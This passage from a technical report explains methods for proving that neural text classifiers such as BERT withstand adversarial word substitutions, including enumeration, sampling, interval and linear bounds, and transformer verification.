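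A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is in NP, because anyone who receives one can count the changed words, look them up in the candidate sets and run the classifier once. Deciding whether the classifier is robust is in coNP, because a single adversarial example is a quick-to-check refutation. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a classifier is robust when it is. Counting adversarial examples is at least as hard as proving robustness, because a count of zero proves that the set contains none.

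Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) prove the result on counting in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*. They show how to turn any logical formula into a neural network with weights of only +1 and −1, so that the inputs with a certain property correspond one to one to the formula's solutions. Counting a formula's solutions is #P-hard, so counting these inputs is too.

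### A fixed budget makes the proof polynomial

The proving problem becomes easier if the budget $r$ is fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues show that it then takes polynomial time, by the following argument. Let a text have $n$ words, of which $m \ge r$ are open to the attacker, and let $v$ be the size of the largest candidate set, including the original word. One can build every text in the perturbation set by choosing $r$ open positions and then one of at most $v$ words at each. (A text with fewer changes keeps the original word at some of the chosen positions.) Therefore

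$$|B_r(x)| \le \binom{m}{r} v^r \le \binom{n}{r} v^r \le (nv)^r.$$

The last step holds because $\binom{n}{r} = n(n-1)\cdots(n-r+1)/r!$ is at most $n^r$. If one run of the classifier takes time $T(n)$, testing the whole set takes at most $(nv)^r\,T(n)$. Since $T(n)$ is a polynomial, this bound is polynomial in $n$ and $v$ for fixed $r$.

The same enumeration finds an adversarial example if one exists, identifies the nearest one and counts them all, so all four problems can be solved in polynomial time when the budget is fixed. But the budget $r$ is the exponent in the bound on the number of texts, so doubling the length of a text multiplies that bound by 8 at $r = 3$ and by 1,024 at $r = 10$.

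### How long enumeration takes

Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 texts per second and every open position has eight alternatives. The size formula then gives these times for a single text. The column for twelve positions uses the set sizes computed earlier for budgets up to three.

| Budget $r$ | 12 open positions | 100 open positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 2 | 4 seconds | 5 minutes |
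| 3 | 2 minutes | 23 hours |
| 4 | 36 minutes | 187 days |
| 5 | 8 hours | 79 years |

A test set of 1,000 texts takes 1,000 times as long. With twelve open positions, that is about 32 hours at $r = 3$ and 25 days at $r = 4$. With 100 open positions, it is nearly four days at $r = 2$ and over two and a half years at $r = 3$. On one machine, enumeration is practical up to about three changes in short texts and two in long ones. Faster hardware doesn't raise these limits much, since going from three changes to four in the longer text multiplies the work by 194.

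Without a synonym list, checking every substitution becomes impractical at smaller budgets. Checking the plain Hamming ball around a 17-word sentence, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, takes six minutes at $r = 1$ and 1.7 years at $r = 2$. Without a budget, even the text with twelve open positions takes nine years, and the median IMDB review under the rules of Jia and colleagues takes about $3 \times 10^{20}$ years. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) call the computation required by existing verification methods prohibitive. Their method runs a convolutional classifier only once per text, but it uses Levenshtein distance, which also allows insertions and deletions.

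These times are for texts that turn out to be robust. If the set contains an adversarial example, the program can stop as soon as it finds one, so Yang and colleagues use gradients to test the most sensitive positions first. The order makes no difference when proving robustness, because the proof has to cover every text in the set.

*Adversarial Word Substitution* runs this procedure on 200 test inputs from each of three datasets. It uses the same kind of candidate sets as in its attack experiments, with up to five synonyms per position. The table gives the share of inputs on which BERT withstood every permitted substitution.

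| Texts | $r=1$ | $r=2$ | $r=3$ | $r=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Review (single sentences) | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | too slow |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

The IMDB and SNLI figures can't be shares of exactly 200 inputs, so their denominators are uncertain. Because the enumeration is complete, every input that did not pass has an adversarial example within the budget, and there is no gap between an upper and a lower bound. The low SNLI figures are less surprising because the attacker changes only the hypothesis. Hypotheses have eight words on average, so four changes replace half of an average one.

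On the IMDB reviews at $r = 3$, finding an adversarial example took 8 seconds on average, but proving that there was none took 6,448 seconds, or nearly two hours. At that rate, proofs for 100 reviews take about a week. For the single sentences at $r = 4$, finding an example took 257 seconds on average, and completing a proof took only 46. A proof can't be quicker than a search of the same set, so the sentences that passed must have had smaller sets on average. Some of them probably passed because the attacker had few options, rather than because BERT handled them especially well.

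Yang and colleagues point out that enumeration also makes results easier to check. If a complicated verification program reports that a text has no adversarial examples, a bug is hard to rule out. A complete list of texts and predictions is a proof that anyone can check by running the classifier again.

### TextVerifier

Enumeration gives no upper bound on the safe radius until it finds an adversarial example, which may take a long time. Sun and Ruan's tool, TextVerifier, combines enumeration with an attack, so it has both a lower and an upper bound almost from the start. It works in rounds of five stages each, changing one word in the first round ($p = 1$), two in the second, and so on.

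1. Discard words that carry little meaning, which leaves a set $Q$ of open positions.
2. List the combinations of $p$ positions from $Q$.
3. Look up the synonyms for each position in counter-fitted embeddings.
4. Run the classifier on every text with $p$ changes and score each text by how far the probability of the right class falls. If the prediction changes, add the rise in the probability of the wrong class.
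5. Sort the combinations of positions by the best score that any choice of synonyms achieves there.

If any text with $p$ changes fools the classifier, the search ends. The nearest adversarial example is exactly $p$ changes away, because earlier rounds have ruled out anything closer. Otherwise the lower bound rises to $p$, and the program looks for an upper bound. It goes down the sorted list, adding each combination of best replacements to the text until the prediction changes. Then it restores as many of the original words as it can while the text still fools the classifier. The number of words still changed is the upper bound.

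In the earlier review with "superb", "brilliant" and "fun", no single replacement changes the label, so the lower bound after the first round is 1. "Fun" has the highest score, and "superb" and "brilliant" both score zero. Replacing all three words changes the label. The program can then restore "fun" and keep the new label, but it can't do the same with "superb" or "brilliant". The upper bound is therefore 2, and the program has found the pair that greedy search missed.

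The program's bounds are valid whenever it is stopped. If the current bounds are $l$ and $u$, Sun and Ruan report $(l+u)/2$ as the estimate and $(u-l)/2$ as the largest possible error. For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, the bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example were 1 and 9 after the first round, which gives 5 ± 4, and they met at 3 in the third round. The safe radius of that review is therefore 2.

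This definition also adds running time. Once every text with $p$ changes has passed, the nearest adversarial example must be at least $p + 1$ changes away, but the lower bound rises only to $p$. In the example with the two adjectives, the first round already shows that one change is too few and two are enough, but the procedure that Sun and Ruan describe would still go through the much larger second round.

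Counting ordered lists of positions instead of unordered sets may also waste time, because the same text appears more than once. If the program tests the repeats, the third round for twelve positions with eight synonyms each takes eleven minutes instead of two at 1,000 texts per second.

Sun and Ruan tested BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM on four datasets, limiting text length and synonyms to keep the perturbation sets manageable. The last three columns give the average upper bound after the first round.

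| Dataset | Maximum length | Synonyms per word | BERT | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Review | 100 | 50 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| AG News | 50 | 20 | 3.67 | 2.72 | 3.76 |
| IMDB | 50 | 20 | 4.50 | 2.12 | 3.10 |
| Yelp | 50 | 20 | 4.12 | 3.55 | 3.58 |

All twelve averages are lower than those of the six attacks that Sun and Ruan used for comparison. Against BERT, for example, TextFooler changed an average of 3.15 words on Movie Review and 15.55 on IMDB. These averages cover only successful attacks. The length limit also means that the figures here describe short IMDB reviews or parts of longer ones, since the average IMDB review has more than 200 words.

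In an experiment with BERT, the two bounds met by the second round for over 850 of about 900 correctly classified texts. Sun and Ruan present this as fast convergence. It also means that one or two word changes were enough to fool BERT on about 94% of the texts, because the bounds met when the program found an adversarial example. Yang and colleagues found much more robustness to two changes with five synonyms per word. Sun and Ruan's longer synonym lists probably account for a good part of the difference.

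Sun and Ruan report running times only in a plot, for BERT on Movie Review sentences, using a PC with one graphics card. They describe these times as competitive with the attacks, but acknowledge that long texts with many synonyms slow convergence. With ten open positions and 50 synonyms each, the third round alone has 15 million texts, even without repeats, and takes over four hours at 1,000 texts per second.

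### Sampling when the set is too large

Yang and colleagues showed by enumeration that BERT withstands any three word substitutions on 61.5% of IMDB reviews. Their pseudo-dynamic programming attack fooled BERT on 89.9% of reviews when allowed to change up to a quarter of the words. So for roughly half of the reviews, the safe radius is at least three substitutions but less than a quarter of the words, a range in which enumeration is infeasible.

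At such budgets they measure the share of texts in the perturbation set that the classifier gets right:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{|\{x' \in B_r(x) : f(x') = y\}|}{|B_r(x)|}.$$

The classifier is robust exactly when PR is 1. To estimate PR, draw $N$ texts from the set, each with equal probability, and take the share $\widehat{\mathrm{PR}}$ that the classifier gets right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives

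$$\Pr\left(|\widehat{\mathrm{PR}} - \mathrm{PR}| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}.$$

To keep the right-hand side at or below a chosen risk $\delta$, one needs

$$N \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so $N$ must be at least $200 \times \ln 200 \approx 1{,}059.7$, or 1,060 samples. This number does not depend on the size of the set, so a second of computing is enough whether the set contains a hundred thousand texts or $10^{31}$.

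This is consistent with the hardness of counting because the two results concern different kinds of error. Baluta and colleagues show that no efficient random method can approximate the count to within a chosen percentage of the count itself, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. Such a method would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one. Sampling bounds the error as a share of the whole set, and on that scale zero and one are practically the same.

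Baluta and colleagues approximate the count to within a percentage of its true value, using programs that solve logical formulas. Their method can take a very long time in the worst case. It solved 97.1% of their test problems within 24 hours, but the networks had at most about 51,000 parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million.

For an attacker who can choose the text, zero and one are completely different. Suppose all 1,060 sampled texts pass. With 99% confidence, at most about 0.43% of the set is adversarial. In the set of 116,961 texts from the earlier example, that leaves room for about 500 adversarial examples. If there is only one, the sample has less than a 1% chance of including it. (Randomised smoothing does get a guarantee from random sampling, because there the classifier is itself a vote over random copies of the text.)

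A PR of 0.9 gives little protection even against an attacker who guesses at random. If one in ten perturbed texts fools the classifier, an attacker who tries 44 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one that does.

### Why BERT can be both easy to fool and hard to fool by chance

Yang and colleagues measured PR on 1,000 IMDB reviews with 5,000 samples each, allowing changes to a quarter of the words. For BERT, PR was above 0.9 on 90.66% of the reviews. Yet their attack had succeeded on 89.9% of reviews by changing only 4.52 words on average. If both percentages held for the same reviews, at least 80% of them would have both an adversarial example and a PR above 0.9.

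The random texts contained far more changes than the adversarial ones because most random texts use nearly the whole budget. An average review has 215 words by Yang and colleagues' count, so a random version of it would have about fifty replacements if enough positions allow a substitution.

A simplified case shows how both results can hold. Suppose the label of a 215-word review changes only if five particular words are each replaced with one particular synonym. In a random text, about a quarter of the words are replaced, each with one of five synonyms. Each of the five required replacements therefore appears with a probability of about 1/20, and all five appear together with a probability of about $1/20^5$, or one in 3.2 million. A sample of 5,000 texts will almost certainly contain no adversarial example, even though one exists only five changes from the original.

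Yang and colleagues conclude that well-trained models usually withstand word substitution when nobody is attacking them. They compare a writer's choice among synonyms to rolling a die. But real writers favour words that fit the context, and candidate sets contain many that don't. PR therefore measures robustness to artificial noise, which may be higher or lower than robustness to ordinary variation in wording.

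Even rare adversarial examples are also hard to keep far from other inputs, because of concentration of measure. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) study uniformly random $n$-bit inputs in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. A perturbation set with one alternative at each of $n$ open positions and no limit on the number of substitutions has the same structure, if 0 stands for the original word and 1 for the alternative.

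Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of these strings. The question is how many bits an attacker must change to reach an error from a typical string. By a theorem on the shape of such sets, the strings within a given distance of the errors are fewest when the errors themselves form a Hamming ball, for instance all strings with very few ones. This is therefore the best case for the classifier. The number of ones in a random string is about $n/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones begin about 2.33 standard deviations below the middle, so an attacker can reach them from half of all strings by changing at most

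$$2.33 \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2} \approx 1.17\sqrt{n}$$

bits. For $n = 100$, this is about 12 bits. The constant is accurate for large $n$, and Diochnos and colleagues prove a bound of $1.52\sqrt{n}$ for every $n$. However the designer arranges the errors, half of all strings lie within this distance of one.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend the result to any distribution that draws each position independently, which covers candidate sets of any size. Let $D$ be the distance from a random text to the nearest error, let $a$ be its average, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of errors. Changing one word changes $D$ by at most 1, and a standard inequality for such functions bounds the probability that $D = 0$ by $e^{-2a^2/m}$, where $m$ is the number of open positions. But $D = 0$ exactly when the text is itself an error,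 so this probability is $\varepsilon$. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{m \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2}}.$$

For $m = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the average distance is at most 15.2. If errors are ten thousand times rarer, at one text in a million, this bound rises only to 26.3.

Both results assume that the positions vary independently, which is not true of words in real text. Diochnos and colleagues say that their result does not cover the distributions that produce images, voices or other practical data. Inside a perturbation set, the assumption holds if one draws a candidate for every position independently, but a budget breaks it because a change at one position leaves fewer changes for the others. Both papers also count a string as an error only if the prediction differs from the correct label of the *altered* string. This matches this report's definition of an adversarial example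 as long as the candidate words preserve the label.

The results also describe the distance to an error from a random member of the set, rather than from the original text. Suppose there are 100 open positions with one alternative each, and the classifier fails only when at least 62 words have changed. About 1% of the texts are errors. A random text has about 50 changes, so it is typically 12 changes away from an error, while the original is 62 away.

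Concentration of measure can't fully explain the result for BERT. With 215 open positions and an error share of 10%, the formula of Mahloujifar and colleagues bounds the average distance from a random text to the nearest error at 15.7 changes, but it doesn't bound the distance from the original text. Yang and colleagues found adversarial examples about 4.5 changes from the original reviews, probably because BERT's predictions depend heavily on a few words, which an attack can find but random substitution mostly leaves unchanged.

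## Proving robustness by bounding the network's output

When a perturbation set is too large to enumerate, one can instead compute upper and lower bounds on the network's scores that hold for every text in the set. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class, the classifier is robust on the whole set. Computing the bounds can take about as long as running the network a few times, however large the set is. However, the bounds may be wider than the range of scores that texts in the set actually produce, so the proof can fail even when no adversarial example exists.

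### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number inside the network with an interval that contains all the values it could take. Suppose a text consists of the single word "superb", which the attacker may replace with "fine". Their vectors are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. (This network and its numbers are invented.)

1. Enclose the candidate vectors in a box by taking the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. Here $x_1$ lies in $[1, 2]$ and $x_2$ in $[0, 1]$. In a longer text, every open position gets its own box.
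2. Push the box through the layers. Suppose the network has two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is smallest when $x_1$ is smallest and $x_2$ largest, so $h_1$ lies in $[0, 2]$. The expression $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so $h_2$ lies in $[0, 1]$.
3. Compare the worst scores. If the right class scores $h_1 + 1.5$ and the other class scores $h_2$, the right class gets at least 1.5 and the other at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which proves robustness.

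For any weighted sum $z = a^\top x + b$ with $\ell \le x \le u$, the second step gives

$$z \in [\mu - \rho,\; \mu + \rho], \qquad \mu = \tfrac12 a^\top(\ell + u) + b, \quad \rho = \tfrac12 |a|^\top (u - \ell).$$

The real margins are 1.5 for "superb" and 2.5 for "fine", so the bound of 0.5 is 1 below the smallest real margin. The bound combines the right class's lowest score, at the corner $(1, 1)$, which belongs to no word, with the other class's highest score, at $(2, 1)$. No input produces both scores, but intervals do not record which input produced which value. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the smallest real margin would be 0.8 and the bound would be −0.2, so the proof would fail on a robust classifier.

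In the earlier additive example, interval bounds are exact over the box because each word contributes separately to the margin. The margin is 1.5, and the worst replacements lower it by 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, so the lower bound is −0.7, which is the true minimum when all four words can change. The classifier is still robust at $r = 1$, where the lowest margin is 0.6. The bound cannot prove this because the box also contains texts with four changes, and tighter arithmetic over the same box would not help.

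### Training networks to have tight bounds

LSTMs and attention use more than weighted sums and ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, so Jia and colleagues also derived intervals for multiplication and softmax. When two intervals are multiplied, the smallest and largest possible products are among the four products of their endpoints. A softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. A word gets its largest weight when its score is as high as possible and all other scores are as low as possible.

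Interval bounds rarely prove anything about a network with ordinary training, so Jia and colleagues also trained networks to have tight bounds. If $f$ is the usual loss on a training text and $u$ is the highest loss that the intervals allow, training minimises the sum over all texts of

$$(1-\kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u,$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the worst case. The boxes start at zero width and grow to full size as training proceeds. When a convolutional network trained with full-size boxes from the start, its certified accuracy was five points lower.

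The box can also fit the candidate vectors poorly. If they lie along a diagonal, most of the box is empty. Jia and colleagues therefore added a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before they draw the box, so that training can arrange the candidates to fill more of it. Without this layer, or when they drew the box before applying it, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

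The next table covers the remaining models. The bag-of-words models average or add up word vectors, and the attention model matches words in the hypothesis with words in the premise.

| Task and model | Ordinary training: certified | Ordinary training: under attack | Training on bounds: certified | Training on bounds: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 0.8% | 9.6% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
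| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 2.3% | 40.5% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4% | 40.3% | 72.4% | 73.7% |

After training on bounds, the two accuracies differ by at most 2.3 points, so robust accuracy is known almost exactly. The LSTM has the lowest certified accuracy, perhaps because it processes words in sequence and small losses grow from word to word.

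After training on randomly altered copies, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is even wider on SNLI than on IMDB. The attention model kept 70.8% accuracy under attack, nearly as much as after training on bounds, but its certified accuracy was only 1.4%. For short hypotheses with few candidate substitutions, checking every combination could determine the true robust accuracy.

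Training on bounds lowers ordinary accuracy on SNLI as well as on IMDB. For the SNLI bag-of-words model, it fell from 83% to 79%. The IMDB convolutional network trained on bounds classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower accuracy than the ordinarily trained network achieved on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

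Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual, but certifying 1,000 reviews afterwards took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack needed over three hours for the same reviews. The remaining errors were also less alarming, since only 14% of them occurred on reviews where the network had originally given the right class more than 70% probability. The attack usually either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed, so training had nearly eliminated errors that require many changes.

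### Building the budget into the bounds

Huang and colleagues replace the box with a shape that depends on the budget. Let $x$ be the sequence of word vectors of the original text, and let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the sequences for all texts with exactly one substitution. For a budget $r$, they take the convex hull of the points

$$x \quad\text{and}\quad x + r\,(p_m - x), \qquad m = 1, \dots, M.$$

They call this shape a simplex. Each corner stretches a single substitution to $r$ times its real size. To see that the simplex contains every permitted text, take a text $x'$ with $j \le r$ changes. Since the changes affect different positions, they add up:

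$$x' = x + \sum_{s=1}^{j} (p_{m_s} - x) = \Big(1 - \frac{j}{r}\Big)\, x + \frac{1}{r} \sum_{s=1}^{j} \big[\, x + r\,(p_{m_s} - x) \,\big].$$

The weights on the right are non-negative and add up to 1, so $x'$ is a weighted average of corners. With twelve open positions and eight alternatives each, the simplex has 97 corners at any budget, while the perturbation set at $r = 3$ contains 116,961 texts.

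A weighted sum takes its extreme values at corners, so computing it at each corner gives the intervals for the first layer. Ordinary interval propagation handles the remaining layers. In the additive example, the lower bound is $1.5 - 0.9r$. At $r = 1$ this bound is 0.6, which is exact and is enough to prove robustness, whereas the bound from the box was not.

The simplex becomes loose at larger budgets because it counts the most damaging substitution $r$ times. If the first position is fixed, the largest remaining drop is 0.7. At $r = 2$ the simplex bound is 0.1, while the lowest real margin is 0.4. At $r = 3$ the simplex bound is −0.6, while the lowest real margin is 0.2, which the plain box gives exactly. One can therefore compute both bounds and keep the tighter one for each unit. Adding up the $r$ largest drops at different positions is better still, since it is exact for any weighted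 sum.

Interval bounds do not enforce the substitution budget in later layers, even when the first layer's bounds are exact. Consider the earlier review with "superb", "brilliant" and "fun", where the margin is the stronger adjective's value plus the noun's value, minus 1.0. Suppose the first layer has one unit for each word. With one substitution allowed, either adjective's unit can fall from 1.4 to 0.2, or the noun's unit can fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The next layer's bounds are computed from these three intervals alone, so they allow all three units to fall at once. The lower bound on the margin is then $0.2 + 0.2 - 1.0 = -0.6$, the same as with no budget, while the lowest real margin at $r = 1$ is 0.6.

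Huang and colleagues also train their shallow convolutional networks to have better bounds, allowing up to three substitutions during training and between one and six in testing. They report much better verified accuracy than before, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

### Counting changes word by word

A network that reads one word at a time makes it possible to keep count of the changes throughout. Let $H_{i,j}$ be a box that contains every internal state the network can reach after $i$ words with exactly $j$ of them changed. If $F(H, w)$ is the set of states after the network reads the word $w$ from a state in $H$, then

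$$H_{i,j} = \mathrm{box}\Big( F(H_{i-1,\,j},\, x_i) \;\cup \bigcup_{w \ne x_i} F(H_{i-1,\,j-1},\, w) \Big),$$

where $w$ runs over the allowed replacements at position $i$. The first term keeps the original word, and the others use up one change. A text of $n$ words needs at most $n(r+1)$ boxes.

In the same review, the state after the two adjectives is the value of the stronger one. It is 1.4 after zero or one change and 0.2 after two. If exactly one word in the review changes, the noun contributes 0.6 when that word is an adjective and 0.2 when it is the noun. The margin is then 1.0 or 0.6, which proves robustness at $r = 1$. With two changes, the lowest margin is −0.2, from the pair of adjective substitutions that fools the classifier.

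Abstractive Recursive Certification (ARC), which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2021, counts transformations recursively in this way for LSTMs. The user specifies which transformations are allowed and how often each may occur. Bouri and Saoud (2025) report in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* that ARC is effective only up to two substitutions and performs considerably worse beyond that. The boxes in the example stay exact because the state is a single number, but an LSTM's state has many coordinates, so a box around the states from many texts also contains states that no text produces.

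### Bounds for selected positions

Restricting substitutions to an index set $I$ is easier to build into the bounds than a budget. La Malfa and colleagues fix the vectors of all words outside $I$ and pass intervals through the network only for the positions in $I$, which gives tighter bounds because fewer input values vary.

This gives another way to handle a budget because, as shown earlier, a Hamming ball is the union of its fixed-position sets. In the additive example, allowing substitutions at one position at a time gives lowest margins of 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3. All are positive, so the classifier is robust at $r = 1$.

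The number of boxes grows with the number of ways to choose $r$ positions, but it does not depend on the number of candidate words. A text with 100 open positions has 161,700 sets of three positions. If bounding each box takes as long as two ordinary runs, and the classifier handles 1,000 runs per second, the proof takes about five minutes. Enumeration with eight alternatives per position takes 23 hours. At $r = 4$, the proof takes about two hours and enumeration about 187 days. However, the bounds must succeed for every box. If they fail for any box, the result remains open unless one enumerates the texts in that box.

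La Malfa and colleagues bounded single positions in this way to prove the guarantee described earlier, that some IMDB reviews withstand any single-word replacement. The network was not specially trained for robustness, but its word vectors mostly captured whether a word was positive or negative rather than its full meaning, so the result may not carry over to richer embeddings. Across their experiments, robustness generally fell as the embeddings gained dimensions.

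### Linear bounds

To get their lower bounds, La Malfa and colleagues adapted two existing tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for LSTMs. Both use linear relaxation, which bounds each unit's value between two linear functions of its inputs instead of two constants. This keeps some of the information constant bounds lose about which values can occur together.

The tiny network shows the difference. With the constant 0.8, interval bounds gave a margin of at least −0.2 and proved nothing. Since $x_1 - x_2$ is never negative in the box, $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ exactly. For $h_2$, write $z = x_1 + x_2 - 2$, which lies in $[-1, 1]$. On this interval the straight line $(z+1)/2$ is never below $\max(0, z)$. The margin is therefore at least

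$$x_1 - x_2 + 0.8 - \frac{x_1 + x_2 - 1}{2} = 0.5\,x_1 - 1.5\,x_2 + 1.3.$$

Its minimum over the box is 0.3, at $(1, 1)$, so the proof now succeeds.

Minimising the linear function over the words themselves gives a tighter bound. The function equals 0.8 for "superb" and 1.8 for "fine", so the bound rises to 0.8, the lowest real margin. In a longer text, a linear bound has a separate term for each position, so one can apply a budget as in the additive example, by subtracting the $r$ largest drops. This keeps the budget through all the layers, but the lines must still hold on the whole box, including texts with more than $r$ changes.

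If a proof still fails, one can split the perturbation set and bound the network's output on each part separately. Splitting by the word at one position fixes that word within each part, so no uncertainty remains there. Splitting at every position amounts to enumerating the whole set, so the method helps only if most parts can be proven robust after a few splits.

### Why self-attention loosens the bounds

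Transformers, the networks behind BERT and today's large language models, combine information from different words through self-attention. The network computes three vectors for each word, a query, a key and a value, and arranges them as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V,$$

where $d$ is a fixed scaling number. Each entry of $QK^\top$ measures how well one word's query matches another word's key. The softmax turns these scores into weights, and the network uses the weights to average the values.

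In an attention layer, a changed word can alter both factors of a product, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Interval arithmetic ignores any dependence between the factors, so if $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, it puts $x \cdot x$ in $[-1, 1]$ even though a square cannot be negative. The softmax loosens the bounds in a similar way. If two scores each lie in $[-1, 1]$, either attention weight can reach 0.88, and the intervals allow both to do so at once, although the weights must add up to 1. The network then multiplies these weights by values that also vary. After one layer, a change to a single word can affect the vectors at every position, so the next layer starts with wider intervals everywhere.

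The SNLI attention model reaches 72.4% certified accuracy, so networks with attention can be certified. But that model was trained to have tight bounds, and it has far fewer layers than BERT.

Shi and colleagues gave an early set of linear bounds for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). For a product $xy$ with $x$ in $[\ell_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[\ell_y, u_y]$, the upper bound is a plane:

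$$xy \le u_y\, x + \ell_x\, y - \ell_x u_y.$$

The upper plane that Shi and colleagues use to bound $xy$ follows from $(x - \ell_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$. A second upper plane follows from $(u_x - x)(y - \ell_y) \ge 0$. If $x$ and $y$ both lie in $[0, 1]$, the two planes reduce to $xy \le x$ and $xy \le y$. Neither plane is better everywhere. At $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the plane that Shi and colleagues use gives 1, while the second gives the correct value, 0. At $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, their plane gives the correct value, 0, and the second gives 1.

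DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of some unknowns. Different quantities can share unknowns, so subtracting a quantity from itself gives zero, whereas interval arithmetic gives a range. DeepT extends ordinary zonotopes to several ways of measuring the size of a perturbation.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, return to the two planes. The smaller of two upper bounds $a$ and $b$ is always valid, but it is not linear, and carrying both through every layer would take exponentially long. They write it as

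$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

and replace the ReLU with the line $\alpha(a-b)$, which never lies above it for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The result is $(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b$, a mixture of the two planes. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the bound of Shi and colleagues.

The method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The rule-based version picks $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$ for each product, whichever leaves less area between the ReLU and its bounds. The optimising version adjusts all the values of $\alpha$ by gradient descent and stops when the lower bound on the margin becomes positive. Every value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early cannot produce a false proof.

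Liu and colleagues compared the rule-based and optimising versions with the method of Shi and colleagues on ten sentiment classifiers and 1,400 verification tasks. The classifiers were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and TinyBERT, a smaller BERT with four layers. The improvement over Shi's method grew with the number of layers. The methods performed about equally with one layer, but with six, the rule-based version certified a radius up to 1.8 times as large as Shi's, and the optimising version up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest ratio was about 2.7. In a few tasks, the rule-based version did worse than Shi's method.

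| Model | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, rule-based | BuFFeT, optimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.06 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Six layers | 11.4 seconds | 12.6 seconds | 16 minutes |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 4.7 minutes |

The perturbations in these experiments change a single word's vector, and the sum of the changes in its coordinates may not exceed $\epsilon$. The experiments measure the largest $\epsilon$ for which the proof succeeds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting ball around the word's vector may contain few meaningful words. A larger certified ball therefore may not cover more synonyms, and the results give no certified accuracy for a substitution set. Applying the same bounds to boxes around candidate vectors could provide that accuracy.

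A proof at $r = 1$ must also cover every position. At 16 minutes per position, a 17-word sentence takes about four and a half hours with the six-layer model. Checking one fixed set should take less time than searching for the largest $\epsilon$, but standard BERT has twelve layers, twice as many as the deepest model here.

### Growth bounds

Instead of following a set of inputs through the network, one can limit how fast the output changes. For a function $F$ with several inputs and outputs, Bouri and Saoud define a growth bound matrix $\mathcal{M}$ whose entries satisfy

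$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le \mathcal{M}_{ij}$$

for every input $x$ in the region of interest. By the mean value theorem, a change $\delta$ in the input then changes each output by at most

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\, |\delta_j|.$$

If $F$ is the margin of the whole classifier and the sum is smaller than the original margin for every permitted text, the classifier is robust. The sum has one part per position, so with a budget of $r$ substitutions, its largest possible value is again the total of the $r$ largest parts.

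The growth bound can be loose because it ignores the direction of change. In the tiny network, the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of $x_1$ and 2 per unit of $x_2$. Replacing "superb" with "fine" moves each coordinate by 1, so the bound allows the margin to fall by 3, from 1.5 to −1.5, although the margin actually rises to 2.5. The growth bound therefore cannot prove this network robust, even though interval bounds did.

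Bouri and Saoud use the matrix mainly in training, where they add the sum of its entries to the loss. For a network of LSTMs that read the text in both directions, this reduced the sum from 96.5 to 45.3. An epoch took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for training on interval bounds. They also derive the matrix for convolutional networks and for S4, a network that processes a sequence through repeated linear updates. Smaller entries suggest a less sensitive network, but proving robustness for a particular text requires comparing the bound with that text's margin. The bound must cover the whole computation from the words to the scores, so a matrix for one layer or one LSTM step is not enough.

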